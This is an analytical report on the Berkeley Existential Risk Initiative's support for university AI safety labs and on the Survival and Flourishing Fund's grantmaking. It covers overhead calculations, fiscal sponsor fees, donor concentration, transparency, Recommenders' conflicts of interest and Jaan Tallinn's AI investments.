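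A more serious problem is that BERI often provided money as well as administrative help, so a researcher who imagined doing without BERI may have imagined losing the grant too. A donor choosing between giving through BERI and giving directly to the university needs to know what would have happened if the university had received the same money, and BERI did not ask that.

A fairer test would compare similar jobs. A lab could record how long BERI and the lab's university each took to hire ten short-term assistants, and how many hours the researchers spent on the paperwork. BERI planned to keep some records of this kind in 2017, but the survey relies on people's impressions.

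### How much a university takes

The money that a lab can save on overhead depends heavily on how the university treats the grant. Suppose a donor gives G dollars and the university charges indirect costs at a rate r on the lab's direct costs, meaning its own expenses such as salaries and travel. If the lab spends L, the university takes rL, and the two have to add up to the grant:

L + rL = G, so L = G/(1 + r)

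At an overhead rate of 60 per cent, a lab with a $300,000 grant can spend $187,500. The university takes the other $112,500, which is 37.5 per cent of the grant. That rate is near the top of what American universities charge on government research. Private donors often set much lower limits, so it is a poor guide to what universities take from their grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, for example, limits universities' indirect costs to 10 per cent of direct costs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, a much smaller source of grants, has the same limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application* asked charities with 100 or more employees, which includes almost every university, to keep overhead to 15 per cent of the total requested, or 17.6 per cent of direct costs. SFF has since replaced the form, so the rule may have changed.

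If the university instead deducts a fee f from a whole gift G, the lab keeps G(1 − f). A 5 per cent fee would leave $285,000.

SFF's entries don't show what Berkeley or Cambridge deducted from Tallinn's gifts, so the table uses the limits that funders set, a minimum that Harvard sets, and two assumed rates.

| What the university takes from $300,000 | Left for the lab |
|---|---|
| 60% of direct costs (assumed) | $187,500 |
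| 15% of the total, SFF's limit | $255,000 |
| 15% of direct costs, Harvard's minimum | $260,870 |
| 10% of direct costs, a common limit among funders in this field | $272,727 |
| Gift fee of 5% (assumed) | $285,000 |
| No charge | $300,000 |

BERI could save a lab at most $45,000 in overhead on a grant of this size if SFF's limit applied, and nothing if the university took no overhead from gifts.

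Universities do not always accept a donor's limit on indirect costs. The University of Utah accepts one if the funder publishes it and applies it to every institution. But according to *Indirect Costs*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the faculty has required at least 15 per cent on foundation awards since November 2025. A lab whose funder pays less has to make up the difference, for instance by charging part of a professor's salary to the grant. Under a 10 per cent limit, the gap on a $300,000 grant would be $13,636. SFF's limit would leave no gap, because Harvard's minimum comes to 13 per cent of the whole grant.

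Harvard also exempts capital equipment from the charge. If $200,000 of the grant were for computers, its minimum overhead would fall from $39,130 to $13,043. If Berkeley has a similar exemption, buying CHAI's compute cluster through BERI would have saved little overhead, and the main benefit would have been quicker buying and hiring.

### Who pays for the free service

BERI has to pay its own staff, accountants and lawyers, and other charities charge for similar work. Tides, a large American fiscal sponsor, takes 9 per cent of a project's annual revenue. Social Good Fund, which was the receiving charity for one of SFF's 2021 grants, takes 8 per cent under its standard agreement and 6.5 per cent under another. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which hosts free software projects, keeps 10 per cent from most of them. Its *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* says that this generally doesn't cover all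 the Conservancy's work.

At these rates, a group with $300,000 would keep between $270,000 and $280,500, close to the $272,727 it would keep at a university that charged 10 per cent of direct costs. Whoever administers a small group, the work costs roughly the same as a modest university overhead.

University groups don't pay BERI a fee, so donors cover the cost separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended $982,000 for BERI's general support, with $654,000 from Tallinn over four rounds and $328,000 from Moskovitz in 2026. Between 2020 and 2026, SFF also recommended about $7.64 million through BERI for particular groups and projects, excluding matching pledges. It therefore recommended about $13 for BERI itself for every $100 meant for a group or project.

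This is only a rough measure of what BERI costs to run. Open Philanthropy and other donors also contribute, the projects BERI sponsors may too, and part of the 2026 money is probably for expansion. But BERI has become cheaper relative to its work since 2017, when its core operations budget was two-thirds of what it planned to spend on CHAI's contractors.

For a donor, giving through BERI is much cheaper than giving to a university that charges 60 per cent, costs about the same as giving to one that charges SFF's maximum, and is more expensive than a gift on which the university charges nothing. In most of these cases, the stronger reason to use BERI is not cost but that it can act quickly or do things the university can't.

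Some of the lab's saving is also a loss to the university. Indirect cost charges pay for heating, networks and building upkeep, and Utah stresses that these are real expenses. An assistant employed by BERI may use the same office and network as a university employee, but the university receives nothing towards those expenses.

A donor could combine the routes. Coefficient Giving does not let the main recipient charge overhead on money it passes to a subcontractor. If a university received $300,000 and passed $100,000 to BERI, it could take at most $18,182 from the rest. That would leave the lab $281,818, some of it for university posts and some for flexible help. But the university would have to agree to the subcontract, and getting that agreement could take as long as the delays the lab hoped to avoid.

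### Delays before the money arrives

BERI can also make it easier to apply for a grant. In 2025 the University of Southern California allowed only one application to SFF. According to the university's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, only faculty could lead the application, and they had to enter an internal competition five weeks before SFF's deadline. This ruled out postdoctoral researchers as leads, and a professor could have lost to a colleague before SFF saw the proposal.

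The university may have been following SFF's instructions, because the older application form asked for only one application per organisation. SFF evidently made exceptions for BERI, since it recommended money for several BERI collaborations in the same round. SFF now accepts separate applications from different labs at one university, so BERI's advantage has probably shrunk.

A foreign university can face a different delay while an American funder establishes that the university is equivalent to a US public charity. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) warns applicants that this can take up to 90 days. Using BERI avoids the wait, which could help a smaller university that, unlike Cambridge, has no fundraising charity.

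### Staff outside the university

People BERI employs for a lab usually don't get the university's benefits or routes to promotion. They may also need a professor to request library access for them or take responsibility for their research. Universities draw these distinctions, as Southern California's rule on who could apply shows. It is harder to tell whether the distinctions have harmed the careers of BERI's staff, since some, such as the visiting scholar and non-resident fellows on the Berkeley standards team, may not have wanted university jobs.

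The loss is small in a job that lasts a few weeks, but it grows with time. A researcher who spends three or four years on BERI's payroll may have less job security than a university colleague doing the same work, and a weaker claim to the next academic post.

### Two administrations

A group with money at both BERI and its university has to learn two sets of rules. Its manager might buy a laptop through BERI and a plane ticket through the university, keep two budgets, and remember which account can pay which person. The survey suggests that this was a minor nuisance, since 22 of the 23 respondents said that BERI had not slowed down any of their projects. But the survey may have missed people who stopped using BERI because they found the arrangement too much trouble.

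A more serious worry is that BERI lets universities avoid improving their administration. If the professors who complain most about slow hiring can use BERI instead, the university hears fewer complaints. Bernath's post gives this some support. He thought it unlikely that researchers on existential risk faced unusual bureaucratic obstacles, and he wondered whether a similar service could help academics who work on global poverty or animal welfare. If the obstacles are that general, a university that removed them would help everyone on campus, not just the groups BERI accepts.

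The overhead that universities lost is too small to explain much. BERI had provided about $6 million of support to university groups by July 2023. If universities had received that money and taken overhead of 15 per cent of direct costs, they would have earned about $780,000 over six years. Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and others would have shared roughly $130,000 a year, which might pay for one or two administrators in total.

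The more plausible harm is therefore that BERI's service reduced the pressure on universities to reform, but none of the cases proves this, not even the quarrel at Oxford. A five-person lab also has little power to change how a university with 10,000 employees hires people. Its researchers could spend years arguing for a better system and leave before the university adopted one.

### Few donors and annual rounds

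BERI has always depended on a small number of donors. About 70 per cent of its income up to July 2022 came from Tallinn, SFF and Open Philanthropy, according to figures on the EA Forum. Of the $3.02 million payable to BERI under SFF's 2026 recommendations, $2.07 million was to come from Moskovitz and $950,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz was already the main funder of Open Philanthropy, so most of the money still comes from the same two fortunes.

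The annual rounds add more uncertainty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says each takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 Main Round were due by 22 April, and SFF planned to announce the results in September and pay by the end of the year. Groups have to reapply each time, the Recommenders change, and SFF warns that past success does not guarantee another grant. Support can fall steeply, as it did for Berkeley's standards work.

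Applicants also have to prepare for an amount very different from the one they asked for. They can set a minimum, but then they risk getting nothing if the S-Process allocates less. Suppose a lab needs $130,000 to employ a researcher for a year and sets a minimum of $100,000. If the S-Process allocates it $90,000, that money goes to other applicants instead. With a lower minimum, the lab would get the $90,000, enough for about eight months, and would have to find the rest.

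Speculation Grants ease the problem, since most recipients get the money within a month of approval. A university would not necessarily offer more security. One researcher who put a question to Schmidt Sciences works at a university that requires full funding in advance for any multi-year postdoctoral post. A lab there that relied on one-year gifts could offer only one-year contracts. The uncertainty comes mainly from how the donors give, so a group would face much of it whether its money went through BERI or a university.

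BERI is particularly vulnerable because the same donors support both the groups and the staff who serve them. In 2021 SFF recommended $1.65 million for university groups through BERI but nothing for BERI's general support. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both cut back, a lab might lose its grant in the same year that BERI lost the person who handled the lab's payments. A university's payroll office is less exposed because the university also has tuition, endowments and government grants.

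### What the public can see

SFF learns a good deal about the groups that apply. Its older application form asked for a budget, an organisation chart and a list of what each staff member earned, without names. SFF could share these with its evaluators and other funders, but promised not to share them more widely without permission. The public sees only a line on SFF's list, usually with the words "general support".

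Money at a public university is open to more scrutiny than money at BERI, a private charity. Journalists can use public records laws to ask Berkeley how it spent a gift, and British universities have similar obligations, but BERI has none. It publishes annual reports and files a tax return that anyone can read, but a charity's return gives totals for the organisation and seldom shows what each lab bought. The EA Forum's undercount of SFF's support for SERI shows how easily this money can be missed.

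The difference is smaller at a private university such as Stanford or Chicago, which doesn't have to answer records requests about its gifts. Public universities don't volunteer much information either, and Cambridge has not published how David Krueger's group spent its $1 million. The lack of information is well documented, but there is no documented harm from it and no known misuse of BERI's money in any of these cases.

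Outsiders still have good reason to want more detail, especially because Critch helped create both BERI and SFF. BERI could provide most of it in a short annual table of each collaboration's income, spending on staff, equipment and travel, and year-end balance.

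## Who chose the grants, and their ties to the recipients

Several people who built SFF or evaluated applications for it also worked for groups it supported. SFF has had a rule that keeps Recommenders out of decisions about groups they have ties to. It doesn't publish who recused themselves in each round, so outsiders can't check how it handled these ties, even though they can find many of them.

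### The overlapping roles

| Person | Part in choosing grants | Tie to a recipient | SFF's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Established SFF, co-designed the S-Process | Research scientist at CHAI | $898,000 for his work there, 2021 |
| Andrew Critch | As above | Co-founder and volunteer President of BERI | $982,000 for BERI's general support, 2020–2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Main funder, co-designed the S-Process | Co-founder of CSER | $292,000, 2019–2021 |
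| Oliver Habryka | Co-designed the S-Process, Recommender in 2021 | Leads Lightcone Infrastructure | About $5.5 million, 2024–2026, including matching pledges |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Recommender in 2025 | Leads the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at Cambridge | $280,000, 2024 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) discloses these ties on its home page, which lists Critch's posts just above its grants. The $898,000 grant is the most awkward case, because it supported the job of the man who had set up the fund. SFF's list doesn't show who backed that grant or whether Critch had any part in the decision. Critch's post at BERI is unpaid, so he has less to gain from BERI's grants.

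In its first months, BERI made grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, which Critch co-founded, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he once worked as a research fellow.

Tallinn's tie to CSER is different, because the money was originally his own and donors often support centres they helped to start. The tie matters mainly if someone treats SFF's grants to CSER as an independent assessment of its work. Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme received its recommendation in 2024, the year before he served as a Recommender.

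A newer overlap involves CHAI itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that Survival and Flourishing Corp, which builds SFF's software, invited nine organisations to give opinions on 30–35 proposed grants. Four agreed to be named: CHAI, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF recommended $1.95 million for the last three in the 2026 Main Round, excluding matching pledges.

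The company wanted advice from groups working in the same area as the proposed grants, so some of these groups may have been judging rivals or partners. Their opinions don't bind the company, but it used them to decide which grants it would refuse to handle. It usually tells Speculators and Recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but not who gave them. At first it also told them, wrongly, that the panel could veto grants.

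### How the conflict rule works

The fullest account of SFF's rule comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. Mowshowitz, a blogger, was one of six Recommenders in a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million. The rule worked like this:

1. The Recommenders look through the list of applicants and declare any conflicts of interest.
2. At the first meeting, the group votes on each declared conflict. It votes again if a new one comes up later.
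3. A Recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion.
4. That Recommender can't give the applicant any money, but the others can.

SFF barred Recommenders from judging applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest, instead of just flagging the conflict. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from two applicants, the Median Foundation and Lightcone. He agreed that this was necessary for the Median Foundation but was unsure about Lightcone, which he believed lost a decent amount of money as a result. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, was a Recommender in the same round. The rule should have stopped him from funding it too, although Mowshowitz describes only his own recusals.

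Mowshowitz thought the ban on funding mattered less than people might expect, because other Recommenders often make up the difference. Whether they do depends on how much they like the applicant. In the earlier example of Ada and Ben, Ada gave the laboratory $40,000. If she had a conflict, all six of her slices would go to the summer school instead. Ben would give the laboratory one slice at most, so its grant would fall to $10,000 or nothing.

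The rule is less useful for stopping two Recommenders from funding each other's groups as an exchange of favours. Mowshowitz wrote that the Recommenders had plenty of chances to act strategically, since the software showed them how changing their numbers would move the money. But he thought everyone had done their best to cooperate honestly.

An outsider can check little of this. In the 2025 round, for example, Ó hÉigeartaigh sat on the Main Track, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant for his Cambridge programme that year. If the programme applied and the 2021 rule still held, he would have had to leave the decision to the other eleven Recommenders. One of them, Irene Solaiman, had also served on the Fairness Track in 2024, when that track provided most of the programme's grant. The others could still have recommended a second grant without him, so perhaps the programme didn't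 apply, or applied and nobody backed it strongly enough.

It is also unclear how a recusal affects the synthetic mean. Suppose the other eleven Recommenders all valued the first dollar for the programme at 6 points. The average would be 6 if the software left Ó hÉigeartaigh out, but 5.5 if it counted his valuation as zero.

SFF's announcements for 2024 and 2025 break down the recommendations by track but not by person, and they list no conflicts or recusals. Recommenders can also stay anonymous, which keeps readers from looking for their ties to applicants. Three of the six stayed anonymous in Mowshowitz's round, six of the twelve in 2024 and three of the twelve in 2025.

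Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. It marked two grants this way in 2025, neither of them to a university. The original rule in 2021 let any one Recommender keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it. Mowshowitz and his colleagues unanimously gave up this power, partly because they worried that if they didn't object to a grant, people would think they endorsed it.

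A past S-Process participant also remembered "disclosure and conflict of interest policies" in the EA Forum thread *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, but gave no details. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, has published a summary of its conflict of interest policy. SFF could go further without naming anyone by listing the number of recusals next to each grant.

The Initiative Committee needs a rule on conflicts of interest at least as much as the Recommenders do, because Tallinn and Critch take part in its discussions and its voters are anonymous. Mowshowitz's account describes a normal round, so it doesn't show how the committee handles such conflicts.

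### What it was like to be a Recommender

Mowshowitz attended four long meetings and spent many hours reading applications, but still felt short of time. The Recommenders investigated only some of the applicants, and usually one person looked into each of these, not for very many hours. Mowshowitz wrote that several applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". He suggested paying assistants to research every applicant before the Recommenders started.

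The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now has more evaluators, but they have a lot to read. In 2025 it recommended funding for more than 80 projects. A Recommender who spent an hour on each would need over two working weeks, not counting time spent on unsuccessful applications. For 2026, SFF required Recommenders only to skim each application that had a Speculation Grant.

With so little time, Mowshowitz and his colleagues relied heavily on what they already knew. Applicants had an advantage if a Recommender knew them personally or trusted someone who did. People connected to the effective altruism movement were also more likely to hear about SFF and to know what evaluators wanted. SFF has no formal link to the movement, but most of the money in that round went to organisations whose application titles openly associated them with it.

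Applicants also had a reason to ask for more than they needed. Under the straight-line formula, with a as the value of the first dollar and b as the most the applicant could use, a Recommender keeps funding the applicant until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If c is the value of a dollar elsewhere, the applicant receives:

x = b(1 − c/a)

If a lab's first dollar is worth 10 points and the cut-off is 5, the lab gets half of b, the amount the Recommender believes it can use. If that amount is $200,000, the lab gets $100,000. If the lab makes a credible case for $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before. A professor who honestly asks for $90,000 to support one doctoral student for a year could get only enough for six months.

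Recommenders could reshape the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not done so fully. When he wrote, SFF planned to let them enter any curve that never rises. He also noted that a smaller request was more likely to be funded in full, so a huge request was not always the best choice.

This is one person's account of one round, and Mowshowitz has serious disagreements with effective altruism. But he praised the other Recommenders and served again in 2024 and 2025, so he was hardly hostile to SFF. He also wrote that Recommenders who strayed too far from what the funders wanted could lose influence over the money and might not be invited back.

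### Did a small circle fund itself?

Critics could point out that a few people set up the fund, designed its procedure and worked for some of the groups it paid, and that evaluators favoured applicants they already knew. Because a grant can pay for a professor's first students and postdocs, critics could also make a serious case that this circle helped decide which academics could build a group and whose ideas the next generation learned.

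The 2024 round is the best evidence for this view, because its new Fairness Track backed university labs that the Main Track had ignored. Earlier evaluators had probably also missed academics whom a different panel would have chosen.

In SFF's defence, few people in its early years knew enough about existential risk to judge a research proposal, and many of those who did worked in the field. A panel of outsiders would have had fewer conflicts of interest but might have been worse at telling good projects from bad ones. Universities also made their own appointments. Cambridge hired David Krueger, and Stuart Russell was a Berkeley professor long before SFF existed. SFF's money affected how large their teams could be.

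A grant to an insider did not always leave less money for others. Mowshowitz wrote that any of the six Recommenders in 2021, if given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it because they couldn't find enough good uses. In that round, a strong group from outside the circle was probably more likely to miss out because the Recommenders didn't know of it or because it never applied than because it lost to an insider.

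Changing the Recommenders has limited benefit because some of them return. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn chose them partly at random from a list of candidates and wanted a mix of new and returning people. Three of the six Recommenders named by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024 served again in 2025. Two of them, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, held two of the three Freedom Track seats in both years, and that track directed about two-fifths of the money in 2025. For 2026, however, SFF publicly asked for suggestions of new candidates.

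The public list is a better defence, because critics can use it to find grants such as the one for Critch's post. Later rounds also funded labs at Brown and Rhode Island that had no obvious connection to SFF's founders, though those grants came through a single track. People in the circle probably got money more easily than equally good applicants outside it. There is no evidence that any of them approved a grant to their own group, but SFF publishes too little to rule it out.

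### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build the technology he warns about. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These investments could give him a reason to favour groups that train future employees for AI companies, as CHAI and MATS have done, or to avoid funding academics who threaten the companies' profits.

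Tallinn's DeepMind shares are unlikely to have influenced SFF's grants, because Google bought the company in 2014, five years before SFF began. His connection to Anthropic is more relevant. Eric Rogstad, who discusses the Initiative Committee's grants with Tallinn and Critch, was due to join Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety research in 2026, according to his biography on SFF's website.

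An investor who worries about AI may speed up the race he fears if his money lets an AI company grow faster. He can argue that owning shares gives him a chance to make the company more careful, and that someone less worried would otherwise have bought them. Whether the investment makes AI safer depends on how much influence he has over the company's decisions.

Tallinn's other spending doesn't suggest that he protects AI companies from criticism. In 2026 SFF recommended $1.02 million from him for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks, such as an AI system escaping from its test environment.

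An effect on the university grants is harder to rule out, because a lab that Tallinn passed over to protect an investment would not appear on the list. But there is no evidence that this happened, and the 2024 round suggests otherwise, because the track that backed most of the university labs had invited work against monopolies in AI.
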